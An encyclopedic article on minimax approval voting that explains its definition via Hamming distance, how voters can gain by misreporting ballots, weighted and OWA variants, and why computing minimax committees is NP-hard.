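# Minimax approval voting: manipulation, computational hardness and strategyproof approximation

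## Approval ballots, Hamming distance and the minimax committee

Minimax approval voting is a rule for electing a committee. Each voter submits an approval ballot listing any number of candidates she approves of. The rule elects the committee whose greatest distance from any ballot is as small as possible, so that no voter is too far from the result. It is studied in social choice theory, which examines how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, and in the theory of algorithms. Algorithms are relevant because a voter can sometimes get a committee she likes better by misreporting her preferences, and because no known method finds the winning committee quickly in every election. Much of the theory therefore concerns committees that are only approximately minimax.

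*Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting* (LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta, 2007) lists the American Mathematical Society, the engineers' institute IEEE and the Game Theory Society among the bodies that have adopted approval ballots. Almost all elections with these ballots give the seats to the candidates with the most approvals, so a bare majority can win every seat. If 51 of 100 voters approve exactly the same twelve people for a twelve-seat council, those twelve win however the other 49 vote.

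### Ballots and committees as strings

Let n be the number of voters, m the number of candidates and k the number of seats. A ballot is a set P of candidates, which can be written as a string of m zeros and ones with a 1 for each approved candidate. For example, with candidates a, b, c, d and e, the ballot {a, b} becomes 11000. A committee K is also a set of candidates and can be written the same way. The Hamming distance between P and K is the number of positions in which their strings differ. It equals the number of approved candidates who were not elected plus the number of elected candidates the voter did not approve.

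d(P, K) = |P \ K| + |K \ P| = |P| + |K| − 2|P ∩ K|

The subtraction is there because a candidate in both sets appears once in |P| and once in |K| but is no disagreement at all.

In the fixed-size version of the problem, the committee must have exactly k members, and the formula becomes d(P, K) = |P| + k − 2|P ∩ K|. Since |P| and k are constant for any one voter, each additional approved winner reduces the distance by 2. A voter is therefore closer to one committee than to another exactly when the first contains more of the candidates she approves.

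It also follows that a given voter's distance from any committee has the same parity as |P| + k. Her smallest possible distance is the difference between |P| and k, and several committees may share it. For example, with two seats, a voter who approves {a, b, c, d} is at distance 2 from each of the six pairs of candidates she approves. A voter who approves every candidate, or none, is equally far from every committee.

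In the free-size version, where the committee may have any number of members, a committee that contains more of a voter's approved candidates can be farther from her ballot. For the ballot {a, b}, the committee {a} contains one approved candidate and is at distance 1. The committee {a, b, c, d} contains both but is at distance 2, because it also includes c and d, which the voter didn't approve. In this version, each voter has a single favourite outcome, her own ballot.

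### Minisum and minimax

The minisum rule elects a committee that minimises the sum of the distances to all ballots. When the committee size is fixed at k, this is the same as ordinary approval voting, which elects the k most approved candidates. Adding the distance formula over all n voters gives the total number of approvals on the ballots, plus nk, minus twice the number of approvals the committee members receive. Only the last term depends on the committee, so the sum is smallest when the members have the most approvals. When the size is free, electing a candidate adds 1 to the distance for each voter who does not approve of her and subtracts 1 for each voter who does. Minisum then elects every candidate approved by more than half the voters, and may include or exclude a candidate approved by exactly half.

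The minimax rule elects a committee that minimises the largest Hamming distance to any ballot, and this minimum is called OPT. Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis's *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting* gives an election with four voters, five candidates and two seats in which the two rules give different results.

| Voter | Ballot | String | Distance from {a, b} | Distance from {a, c} | Distance from {a, e} |
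|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, e | 11001 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | a, b | 11000 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | a, b, c, d | 11110 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | c, d, e | 00111 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | | | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum | | | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Candidates a and b have three approvals each and the others have two, so minisum elects {a, b}. Voter 4 disagrees with {a, b} on every candidate. The committee {a, c} has a larger total distance, but no voter is farther than 3 from it.

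No committee of two has a maximum distance below 3. Voters 1 and 4 each approve three candidates, and 3 + 2 is odd, so their distances from such a committee can only be 1, 3 or 5. A maximum below 3 would therefore require both voters to be at distance 1, with both committee members on both ballots. The two ballots share only e, so OPT = 3. Removing the size limit would not lower this value, because the ballots of voters 2 and 4 are exact opposites. Their distances from any committee add up to 5, so at least one is 3 or more.

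The committees {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d} also win, tied with {a, c}. Candidates a and b have the same supporters, as do c and d, so replacing a with b or c with d leaves all four distances unchanged. Ties like this are common, and a complete voting rule needs a way to break them.

The last column of the table shows that a voter's distance depends on the length of their ballot as well as on how many of their approved candidates win. Under {a, e}, every voter has at least one approved candidate on the committee, just as under {a, c}, and voter 1 has two. The maximum distance is still 4, because voter 3 approves four candidates and only one of them wins. With k fixed, the number of approved winners determines the distance for any one voter, but if two voters have the same number of approved winners, the one with the longer ballot is farther from the committee.

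With a single seat, minimax can reject the most approved candidate, which can look odd. Suppose the ballots are {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}. Three of the four voters approve a, but electing a puts the fourth voter at distance 4, while electing b, c or d keeps every voter within distance 3. Minimax therefore elects b, c or d, which leaves two voters without an approved winner instead of one.

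### Origin and purpose

Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and Remzi Sanver introduced the rule to voting theory in *A Minimax Procedure for Negotiating Multilateral Treaties*, published in 2004 and again in 2007. A treaty with many open points formally resembles a committee with many open seats, since each point is either in or out. The paper applies the rule to the 1954 negotiation of an oil-pollution treaty among 32 countries, where it would have led to a different outcome from the one the countries reached. They applied the idea to elections in *A minimax procedure for electing committees* (2007).

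The minimax rule had appeared earlier in logic. *Multiple Referenda and Multiwinner Elections Using Hamming Distances* (Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues, 2015) traces it to Konieczny and Pino Pérez's *On the logic of merging* (1998), where it is called "egalitarian merging". Merging here means combining several equally reliable sources, each stated in propositional logic, into one consistent body of information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains. In this setting, the zeros and ones stand for false and true propositions rather than losing and winning candidates.

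Brams and colleagues wanted to guarantee that no voter ends up "too far away" from the elected committee. They connect this aim with the philosopher John Rawls's criterion of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. LeGrand and colleagues make the case for minimax in terms of compromise, and add that a majority of voters can guarantee a specific outcome under minisum but not under minimax. This is because a second copy of a ballot doesn't change the maximum distance, so a thousand identical ballots have the same effect as one.

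That protects minorities, but it is also the most serious objection to the rule. Amanatidis and colleagues give an example in which 21 voters decide four yes-or-no questions. Twenty vote 1100 and one votes 0011. Minimax rejects 1100, although all but one voter chose it, and selects an outcome at distance 2 from every ballot, such as 1010 or even 0000. They suggest that the rule may suit only very small electorates, because a large one is likely to include voters with directly opposed ballots.

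The rule also does not give groups seats in proportion to their size. In an example on Electowiki's *Minimax approval* page, 100 voters approve {A, B, C}, 100 approve {D, E, F}, and one approves {G, H, I}. With six seats to fill, minimax elects two candidates from each set, so the lone voter gets as many seats as each group of 100.

Minimax can leave many decisions tied even when there are few voters. In an example from the same paper by Amanatidis and colleagues, five co-authors vote on four questions about their manuscript, with the ballots 1100, 0100, 1001, 1110 and 0011. Majority voting on each question gives 1100, the exact opposite of the fifth author's ballot. Minimax reduces the greatest distance from 4 to 3, but eleven of the sixteen possible decisions achieve that, so the tie-breaking rule has to choose among them. The eleven are all the decisions except the exact opposites of the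 five ballots. (The paper lists ten of them and leaves out 0000.)

When the committee size is not fixed, the two rules can disagree completely. Brams and colleagues construct an election with five candidates and eleven voters. Ten voters approve three candidates each, one voter for each possible trio, and the eleventh approves nobody. Each candidate has six approvals out of eleven, so minisum elects all five. Minimax elects nobody, because the empty committee is within distance 3 of every ballot and every other committee is at distance 4 or more from at least one. Choosing the empty committee over the full one increases the distance from 2 to 3 for ten voters and reduces it from 5 to 0 for the eleventh. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much weight one gives to the worst-off voter, and Brams and colleagues accept that an isolated minority may sometimes have to give way.

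Partly for this reason, their 2007 version multiplies each distance by a weight equal to the number of voters who cast the ballot divided by the total distance from that ballot to all the ballots cast. Outliers therefore count for less. Suppose one voter casts 100, one casts 110 and two cast 101. The weights are 1/3, 1/5 and 2/3, and the weighted rule elects 101. The plain rule defined above elects 100, which is within distance 1 of every ballot. LeGrand and colleagues, and later Caragiannis and colleagues, dropped the weights, and the later theorems about approximation and manipulation concern the plain rule.

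Brams and colleagues also tried the weighted rule on real ballots. In 2003 the Game Theory Society elected 12 council members from 24 candidates, and 161 members voted, nearly all with different ballots. The society seated the 12 candidates with the most approvals, the least popular of whom had 69. The weighted minimax rule would have replaced four of them. One of the replacements had 31 approvals, the fewest of all 24 candidates. Voters who approved of that candidate would otherwise have been too far from the council.

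### Strategyproofness and approximation ratio

A voting rule R takes the ballots of all voters and returns one committee, with any tie-breaking built in. Whether a voter gains by lying depends on which committees she prefers, and the usual assumption is that she prefers whichever is closer to her true ballot. Brams and colleagues point out that this assumption cannot describe someone who wants a balanced committee, say two women and two men out of four of each, and does not much mind which. Such a voter may have two favourite committees with no member in common, and no single ballot is close to both.

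Given the assumption, write P_i for voter i's true ballot and P_−i for the ballots of everyone else. The rule R is strategyproof if, for every voter i, all ballots P_−i and every alternative ballot P'_i,

d(P_i, R(P_i, P_−i)) ≤ d(P_i, R(P'_i, P_−i)).

Both sides of the inequality measure distance from voter i's true ballot P_i. The left side is the distance to the result when she votes honestly, and the right side is the distance to the result when she casts P'_i instead. When the committee size is fixed, the condition means that no voter can get more of her approved candidates elected by casting a false ballot. A rule that fails the condition is manipulable, and a single election in which one voter gains by lying is enough to prove it.

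The other measure is the approximation ratio, which shows how far a rule can be from the minimax optimum. For each election, the maximum distance of the rule's committee is divided by OPT, and the approximation ratio is the largest such quotient over all elections. Minisum has a quotient of 5/3 in the election in the table above, so its approximation ratio is at least 5/3. LeGrand and colleagues calculated a quotient of about 1.21 for the council that the Game Theory Society elected.

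A rule that always returns a minimax committee has ratio 1, and a rule with ratio 2 always returns a committee within distance 2·OPT of every voter's ballot. If all voters approve the same k candidates, OPT is 0, so a rule with any finite ratio must elect exactly those candidates.

LeGrand and colleagues stated two defects of the rule for committees of fixed size. Finding a minimax committee is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in every election in time polynomial in n and m unless P = NP. Every algorithm that always returns a minimax committee is also manipulable. LeGrand's *Analysis of the Minimax Procedure* (2004), a technical report written soon after the treaties paper, had already proved two versions of the problem NP-complete and described a general strategy for manipulating the rule.

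Both results are about exact minimax committees. Caragiannis and colleagues observe that an algorithm guaranteed to stay within a fixed factor of OPT is itself a voting rule. Neither result prevents such a rule from being fast, strategyproof, or both.

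## How a voter gains by misreporting under an exact minimax rule

An exact minimax rule always elects a committee whose maximum distance equals OPT. It compares committees only by the distance from each to its farthest voter. A single voter who is far from a committee can therefore block it, and a voter who is closer can cast a ballot that makes her appear far from it.

In the 21-voter example of Amanatidis and colleagues, 20 voters choose 1100 and one chooses 0011. The lone voter's ballot prevents 1100 from winning and leaves six outcomes tied, each at distance 2 from every ballot: 0000, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1111.

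Suppose her true ballot is 1010, so she disagrees with the others only on the second and third questions. If she votes honestly, the rule elects 1000 or 1110, and she gets her way on one of the two. If she casts 0011 instead, she appears to disagree on all four questions, and the outcome has to differ from 1100 on two questions rather than one, but she can't choose which two. The six tied outcomes include both her true ballot and its exact opposite, 0101. To be sure of gaining, she needs a lie that leaves only one winning committee.

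### A lie that works under any tie-breaking

LeGrand and colleagues found such a lie for committees of fixed size and used it to prove that every exact fixed-size rule is manipulable. Their election has five candidates (a to e), two seats and six voters.

| Voter | Ballot | Distance from {d, e} | Distance from {c, e} | Distance from {c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 00110 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
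| 2 | 00011 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 00111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 00001 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 10111 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 01111 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum if voter 1 is honest | | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 (lying) | 11110 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum if voter 1 lies | | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The table omits the seven pairs that contain a or b because none can win. Voter 5 does not approve b and voter 6 does not approve a, so each of these pairs is at distance 4 or more from one of those two voters.

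When everyone votes honestly, {d, e} and {c, e} tie with a maximum distance of 2. Voter 1 approves of c and d, so either committee includes one of her candidates and is at distance 2 from her ballot. If she casts 11110 instead, the maximum distance for both committees rises to 4. The committee {c, d}, which contains exactly the candidates she approves of, then wins alone with a maximum of 3.

No tie-breaking method, including a coin toss, can prevent this. The two committees that tie in the honest election are equally far from voter 1, and after the lie there is no tie.

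The example also works for larger committees. If any number of candidates whom all six voters approve are added, with one more seat for each, the added candidates join the original winners. Adding candidates whom nobody approves, or duplicating the other voters' ballots, does not change who wins.

Caragiannis and colleagues give a smaller example in which tie-breaking determines which voter can gain by misreporting. Three voters cast the ballots {a, b}, {b, c} and {b} to fill two seats. The committees {a, b} and {b, c} tie with a maximum distance of 2. If the tie-break elects {a, b}, voter 2 can cast {c} instead of {b, c}. Her new ballot is at distance 3 from {a, b}, so {b, c} becomes the only winner. If the tie-break elects {b, c}, voter 1 can make {a, b} the only winner by casting {a}.

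### Appearing more distant

Adding a candidate to a ballot increases the ballot's distance from every committee without that candidate by 1. Voter 1 in the table added a and b, which raised her distances to the three committees from 2, 2 and 0 to 4, 4 and 2. In the honest election, {c, d} lost because voter 4 was at distance 3 from it. Voter 1's misreport left that distance unchanged but raised the maximum distance for each of the two rival committees to 4.

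The tactic also works with a single seat. Suppose the ballots are {a}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}, and nobody approves the two other candidates, d and e. Electing b or c keeps everyone within distance 2, while a is at distance 3 from the second voter's ballot. If the first voter instead casts {a, d, e}, then b and c are at distance 4 from her ballot, and d and e are at distance 4 from the third voter's. Candidate a then wins alone, with a maximum distance of 3.

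A voter can also add too many names. If she becomes the farthest voter from every committee and her ballot has at least k names, all k winners must come from it. Committees drawn from her ballot are equally far from her, so they tie, and the tie-break may favour the names she added. The lie in the table avoids this because, although all six pairs drawn from 11110 are at distance 2 from it, voters 5 and 6 rule out the five that contain a or b. The added names should therefore be unpopular. LeGrand and colleagues give the general guideline that a voter can often "safely" approve candidates whom the majority rejects, and so force more agreement with her more controversial choices.

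The voter who misreported in the three-voter example did the reverse and withdrew her approval from b, whom everyone approved. She could count on b winning without her, so leaving b out did her no harm and made her ballot look further from the consensus. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, describes both methods as moving a ballot away from the consensus to pull the outcome towards the voter's ideal. He compares minimax to an average, which one extreme value can shift, and minisum to a median, which it barely affects. On a straight line, the point that minimises the greatest distance is the midpoint between the two most extreme values, which is even more sensitive to an outlier than the average is.

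If many voters use the tactic, LeGrand expects approvals and disapprovals of each candidate to even out, which would make the result very unstable even in an electorate that largely agrees. Two misreporting voters are enough to show this in the six-voter election. Suppose voter 2, whose true ballot is {d, e}, also misreports by adding a and b. Every pair of candidates except {a, b} then has a maximum distance of 4, so nine of the ten possible committees tie. One of them is {b, e}, which contains no candidate voter 1 approves of.

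### Without a size limit

In the free-size version, a voter can't rely on added names staying harmless, because the committee can be any size. Exact rules can still be manipulated. Amanatidis and colleagues give an example with four voters, whose ballots are 0100, 0101, 0110 and 0111. Each of these ballots, taken as a committee, has a maximum distance of 2 from the voters' ballots, and every other committee has a larger maximum. If the tie-break elects 0111, voter 1, whose true ballot is 0100, is at distance 2 from the result.

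If voter 1 casts 1000, her ballot is the exact opposite of voter 4's, so any committee's distances from the two ballots add up to 4. A committee can therefore have a maximum distance of 2 only if it is at distance 2 from both. Six committees meet that condition, but only 0100 is also within distance 2 of voters 2 and 3. It is the only winner, and it is identical to voter 1's true ballot.

A different tie-break would only change which voters can gain by lying. The four ballots differ only in their last two entries, so the argument for voter 1 applies to every voter. Each can make her true ballot the outcome by reversing its first two entries, for example by reporting 1011 instead of 0111. Whichever committee the tie-break elects, it differs from the true ballots of three voters, and any one of them can gain by misreporting in this way.

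### Ties in large electorates

Minimax ties more often when there are fewer possible committees and more voters. Sivarajan (2016), in *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods*, considers 1,000 voters who each approve two of four candidates. If every pair of candidates has at least one supporter, then for every pair, some voter approves the other two. Each of the six possible committees is then at distance 4 from some voter, so all six tie. He expects that with a million voters, ten candidates and two seats, all 45 pairs would probably tie as well.

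A single voter can gain by misreporting even when her honest ballot changes nothing. Suppose that two of ten candidates will be elected, that every other voter approves exactly two, and that every possible pair of winners has a maximum distance of 4 from those voters' ballots. Our voter approves a and b. If she casts a ballot with five names, including a and b, a pair taken entirely from her list is at distance 3 from it, and any other pair is at distance 5 or 7. Only the ten pairs from her list still have a maximum of 4, so one of them wins. If the rule breaks ties at random, misreporting raises the expected number of winners she approves from 0.4 to 0.8, whether there are a thousand other voters or a million.

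Another voter can cancel this advantage with a ballot that lists the five remaining candidates. The rule must then elect one candidate from each list, and the first voter's expectation falls back to 0.4.

One voter can change the result for nearly everyone even without lying. In another of Sivarajan's examples, 998 voters approve {A1, A2}, one approves {A1, B2} and one approves {B1, B2}. The last voter is at distance 4 from {A1, A2}, so that committee loses under minimax. Sivarajan names {A1, B2} as the winner, but {A1, B1} and {A2, B2} also have a maximum distance of 2. Each of the three leaves out a candidate with at least 998 approvals.

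### Why the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not settle the matter

These examples are needed because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when preferences follow Hamming distance. By that theorem, essentially only a dictatorship is strategyproof when there are three or more possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order. With three candidates and no size limit, there are eight possible committees and 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. Under Hamming distance, only eight rankings are possible, one for each ballot. For example, no voter can have 110 as her first choice and 001 as her second.

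With fewer possible preferences, there are fewer ways to gain by lying, so a rule may be strategyproof without being a dictatorship, as minisum with a fixed tie-breaking order is. The manipulability of minimax therefore needs its own proof, as Amanatidis and colleagues point out. The theorem does not apply to minimax because preferences are restricted. LeGrand instead argues that it does not apply because the rules may elect sets of any size, but that cannot be the whole reason, since one could treat each set as a single outcome.

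### Rules between minisum and minimax

Since minisum is strategyproof and minimax is not, one might look for a rule between them that protects minorities without rewarding lies. Amanatidis and colleagues define a family of such rules using ordered weighted averages, or OWAs. For each committee, list the voters' distances from largest to smallest as h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ hₙ. The rule has non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, and it elects a committee with the smallest value of

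w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

Each weight applies to a position in the list, not to a particular voter. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) give minimax, and (1/n, …, 1/n) give minisum. Most work on these rules concerns weights that never increase along the list, so a voter farther from the committee counts at least as much as a closer one.

Intermediate weights can reduce the number of ties. In the example of the five co-authors, eleven of the sixteen decisions tie under minimax, but only 1000 and 1101 tie with the weights 6/16, 4/16, 3/16, 2/16 and 1/16.

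OWA rules do not in general remove the incentive to lie. In the four-ballot election above, each of the four tied committees is at distances 2, 1, 1 and 0 from the ballots, so they tie under every OWA rule. After voter 1 casts 1000, the distances from 0100 are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and those from 0101 are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the score of 0100 is lower by w₁ − w₄. If the weights never increase, her lie therefore succeeds whenever w₁ is greater than w₄. Under minisum all the weights are equal, so the four committees still tie and the lie changes nothing.

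Amanatidis and colleagues state three general results, and the free-size half of the first one extends this example:

| Version | Condition on the weights | Tie-breaking for which the rule is manipulable |
|---|---|---|
| Free-size or fixed-size | They never increase, and w₁ is greater than the weight at position 2n/3, rounded down | In favour of candidates with the lowest numbers |
| Free-size | They strictly decrease | Any |
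| Fixed-size | w₁ is greater than some weight between positions (n + 3)/2 and (2n + 1)/3, both rounded down | In favour of candidates with the lowest numbers |

The third result does not require the weights to be non-increasing. None of the three results covers, for example, a rule that gives equal weight to the largest 80 per cent of distances and ignores the rest. Minisum was the only strategyproof rule in the family that Amanatidis and colleagues knew of.

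Barrot, Lang and Yokoo (2017), in *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections*, proved that when committee size is free, the weights never increase and a fixed order breaks ties, every rule that differs from minisum is manipulable. Two candidates are enough. Under minimax, suppose two voters cast 00 and two cast 01. The committees 00 and 01 tie, each with a maximum distance of 1. If the tie-break favours 01, a 00 voter can gain by casting 10, because 01 is at distance 2 from that ballot and 00 then wins alone. If the tie-break favours 00, a 01 voter can gain by casting 11.

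Any departure from equal weights makes the rule manipulable when the number of voters is even, but a slight departure may have no effect when the number is odd. For example, with three voters, the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 always give the same winner as minisum. In general, for an odd number n of voters, this happens when the weights on the (n − 1)/2 largest distances add up to less than the remaining weights.

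Barrot and colleagues also considered rules that return all tied committees. Voters must then compare sets of committees, for instance by the best or the worst committee in each set. Among rules whose weights never increase, minisum was again the only strategyproof one, although some of the others can be manipulated only when there are at least three or four candidates. Breaking ties at random does not make the others strategyproof either, if a voter's satisfaction falls in proportion to distance.

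One experiment measured how often a voter can gain by lying. It used 10,000 random elections for each setting, with 25 voters and three to five candidates, and tried every possible lie by every voter. An election counted as manipulable if at least one voter who knew all the other ballots could have gained. The rules gave equal weight to a set number of the largest distances, from all of them (minisum) down to only one (minimax). The share of manipulable elections rose almost in a straight line from minisum towards minimax. It dipped slightly near minimax when two large blocs of voters had different tastes, but almost every election there was still manipulable. With five candidates, the share for several intermediate rules fell as the electorate grew towards 65 voters. These results measure how often voters have an opportunity to gain by lying, not how often they would find it.

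Sivarajan proposes a different compromise, which raises each distance to a power p before adding them up. A power of 1 gives minisum, and very large powers approach minimax. In one of his elections, 1,000 voters leave all six pairs tied under minimax, and minisum elects a pair with neither member approved by 350 of them. Powers of 2 and 3 both elect a pair for which that number is only 20. But voters can also manipulate these rules, at least when there is no size limit, because voter 1's false ballot in the four-ballot election works for every power above 1. With p = 2, that ballot gives 0100 a total of 10 and 0101 a total of 14.

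### Proximity weights

The weights in Brams, Kilgour and Sanver's 2007 version of minimax deal with outliers more directly. In the 21-voter example, twenty voters cast 1100, and that ballot's total distance from all the ballots is 4, so its weight is 20/4 = 5. The lone 0011 ballot has weight 1/80. Any committee other than 1100 has a weighted distance of at least 5 from the 1100 ballots, while the largest weighted distance for 1100 itself is 4/80. The weighted rule therefore elects 1100, and the lone voter can no longer block it.

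The correction is so strong because the twenty ballots are identical. If all the ballots differ, a ballot's weight is 1 divided by its total distance from the other ballots. An outlier twice as far from the other voters as a typical voter then has half the typical weight, but may still have a large weighted distance from a committee that suits the others. In the Game Theory Society election, where nearly all ballots differed, the weighted rule would still have seated the least approved of the 24 candidates.

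Brams and colleagues prove that the weighted rule is also manipulable. In their example, the ballots are 100, 110, 101 and 101, and the rule elects 101, which is at distance 2 from the second voter's ballot. If she casts 100 instead, there are two ballots each of 100 and 101 with equal weights, so the two committees tie. She prefers 100, so the tie is better for her than a certain win for 101. She gains by moving her ballot towards another voter's, whereas a voter who misreports under the plain rule usually moves away. Imitation helps her because proximity weights give more influence to ballots that resemble others.

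They argue that single outliers would rarely matter in practice. One member of the Game Theory Society approved all 24 candidates, and removing this ballot would not have changed the weighted minimax council, whether its size was fixed at 12 or left open. This is weak evidence for the fixed-size case, because a voter who approves everyone is equally far from every council of 12, so the ballot could only have affected the result by changing the weights of other ballots. Removing a ballot also shows little about what the voter could have achieved by casting a different one of the 16.8 million possible ballots.

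### What a manipulator must know and compute

Brams and colleagues consider manipulation "virtually impossible" in practice, because a voter would need nearly complete information about the other ballots and would then face a very hard computation.

Under the plain rule, a manipulator has to know which ballots will appear, but not how many people will cast each one, since copies do not count. Missing one ballot can ruin her plan. Suppose that a seventh voter with the ballot {a, b, e} joins the election in the table. If voter 1 is honest, {d, e} and {c, e} still tie, and she gets one approved winner. If she casts 11110, eight committees tie with a maximum distance of 4. The committee she wants, {c, d}, is not among them, because it is at distance 5 from the new voter's ballot. None of the eight gives her two approved winners, and {a, e} and {b, e} give her none, so the lie that secured {c,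 d} before the seventh voter joined can now only hurt her.

Computational difficulty is a less reliable obstacle to misreporting. To test a lie, a voter has to find the minimax committee that would result, which is NP-hard. But whoever counts the votes has to solve the same problem to produce a result. Brams and colleagues note that computers can handle 30 or more candidates. The Game Theory Society's election, with 24 candidates and 12 seats, has about 2.7 million possible councils. Testing every possible ballot against every council under the plain rule takes about 45 trillion simple comparisons, which a modern computer can finish in hours. A voter who only considers adding unpopular names has far fewer ballots to test.

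Computer scientists have also asked whether a voting rule could make a successful lie computationally hard to find. Meir, Procaccia and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, analysed the worst-case difficulty of manipulating four prominent multi-winner voting systems. *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* studies the same question for approval-based rules, including minimax. It notes that an approval ballot does not rank committees, so one must first decide how a voter compares them. One option is to assume she prefers the committee with more of her approved candidates. If all committees have the same size, this is the same as preferring the committee closer to her ballot.

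LeGrand and colleagues left open whether minimax elections have algorithms that are NP-hard to manipulate. Such algorithms would offer limited protection, since NP-hardness concerns the worst case and most real elections might still be easy to manipulate. LeGrand conjectures that certain fast methods for finding nearly minimax committees are hard to manipulate because they make many random choices, but has no proof.

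## Why an exact minimax committee is hard to compute

Under minimax, unlike minisum, an algorithm can't score each candidate separately and compare the scores. Whether electing c lowers the maximum distance depends on which voters the other winners already satisfy, so the algorithm has to evaluate whole committees. A computer can check all 2.7 million possible councils in the Game Theory Society election, but with 100 candidates and 50 seats there are about 10^29 possible committees.

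The theory of NP-hardness gives a reason to doubt that any algorithm, even one that doesn't check every committee, can be fast on every large election. The first step is to turn the task into a yes-or-no question: given the ballots, the committee size k and a target distance d, does some committee of size k lie within distance d of every ballot? An algorithm that answers this question also finds OPT, by trying d = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes. If the answer is yes, anyone who knows such a committee can prove it by computing its distance to each of the n ballots. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs of this kind.

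A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, which translates each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one.

### From Vertex Cover to an election

In a graph, each edge joins two vertices. Vertex Cover, an NP-hard problem, asks whether some k vertices include at least one endpoint of every edge. LeGrand used it in 2004 to prove that finding a minimax committee is hard, and Amanatidis and colleagues build on his reduction. Each vertex becomes a candidate, each edge becomes a voter who approves its two endpoints, and the committee has k seats.

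Every ballot P has two names, so its distance from a committee K is 2 + k − 2|P ∩ K|. A voter with no approved winner is at distance k + 2, a voter with one is at distance k, and a voter with two is at distance k − 2. If the committee covers every edge, no voter is farther away than k. If it misses an edge, the voter for that edge is at distance k + 2. OPT is therefore at most k when the graph has a cover of size k, and k + 2 when it has none. (It is usually exactly k in the first case, but drops to k − 2 if some committee contains both endpoints of every edge.)

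A triangle with vertices a, b and c gives three voters. By symmetry, one committee of each size is enough to find OPT:

| Seats | Committee | Voter {a, b} | Voter {b, c} | Voter {a, c} | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | {a} | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| k = 2 | {a, b} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With one seat, OPT is k + 2 = 3 because no single vertex touches all three edges. With two seats, any two vertices together touch every edge, so OPT is k = 2.

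The election takes little longer to write down than the graph, so a polynomial-time algorithm for minimax would solve Vertex Cover in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The problem stays hard even if every voter approves only two candidates. Polynomial-time algorithms can still find good approximations. The reduction does not rule them out, because k + 2 is only slightly more than k when k is large.

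### The free-size problem

The free-size version has been studied for longer as the Minimum Radius or Hamming Center problem in coding theory and as Closest String in computational biology. In *Can You Solve Closest String Faster than Exhaustive Search?*, Abboud, Goldenberg and colleagues (2023) mention as an application the design of primers, short pieces of DNA that should match several target regions as closely as possible.

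LeGrand and colleagues credit Frances and Litman (1997) with proving that the free-size problem is NP-hard, and derive the hardness of the fixed-size problem from that result. Given a polynomial-time algorithm for fixed size, one could solve the free-size problem in m + 1 runs by trying every k from 0 to m and keeping the best committee. Amanatidis and colleagues note that this reduction is looser than the one from Vertex Cover, because it needs answers about many elections instead of translating one instance into one election.

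A direct reduction is also possible. Misra, Nabeel and Singh (2015), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting*, encode logical formulas as elections. A simplified form of their idea reduces from 3-SAT and covers both versions at once. A 3-SAT formula is a set of clauses, each listing three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true.

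For each variable x, create two candidates, "x" and "not x", and add one spare pair, z and z′. If there are q pairs in all, there are 2q candidates. Set the target distance to q and create these voters:

- One voter approves nobody and another approves everybody. A committee of size s is at distance s from the first and 2q − s from the second, so both are within q only if s = q.
- For each pair, one voter approves exactly its two members. She is within distance q only if at least one of them wins. With q seats and q pairs, each pair must supply exactly one winner, so the committee spells out an assignment of true and false.
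- For each clause, one voter approves its three entries and z. Her distance is 4 + q minus twice her number of approved winners, so she needs at least two. At most one of them can be z, so at least one entry in the clause is true.

Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a suitable committee once we add z. The first two ballots force the committee to have q members, so the argument holds whether or not the election rules fix the size in advance.

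### Rules close to minisum

Some of the weighted rules of Amanatidis and colleagues differ only slightly from minisum, and whether they are easy to compute depends on which distances they leave out. The problem stays easy if the rule ignores a fixed number c of the largest distances. For each possible set of c voters to leave out, an algorithm can find the minisum committee for the rest, then choose the committee with the smallest total distance.

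Minimizing the sum of the voters' distances becomes NP-hard if the rule ignores just the smallest distance. Suppose an election has n voters, m candidates and no fixed committee size, and exactly half the voters approve each candidate. Each candidate adds n/2 to the sum of distances whether elected or not, so every committee has the same sum. A rule that adds up all distances except the smallest must therefore make the smallest distance as large as possible. Swapping winners and losers turns a distance of x into m − x, so it turns the rule's chosen committee into a minimax committee. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that minimax is NP-hard even in these elections, so the rule that ignores one distance is NP-hard too.

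### When few seats or few voters make it easy

LeGrand and colleagues point out two cases that can be solved in polynomial time. If k is constant, an algorithm can check every committee, since there are at most m^k. If the number of voters is constant, an algorithm can solve an integer program with one constraint per voter, and the polynomial bound follows from a theorem of Papadimitriou.

A simpler argument also explains the second case. Candidates with the same supporters are interchangeable, so two committees are of the same kind if they take the same number of members from each group of such candidates. There are at most 2^n groups, because n voters can form at most 2^n different sets of supporters. In the four-voter election in the first section, a and b have the same supporters, as do c and d, so the ten possible pairs come in five kinds. With a constant number of voters, the number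 of kinds is polynomial in m.

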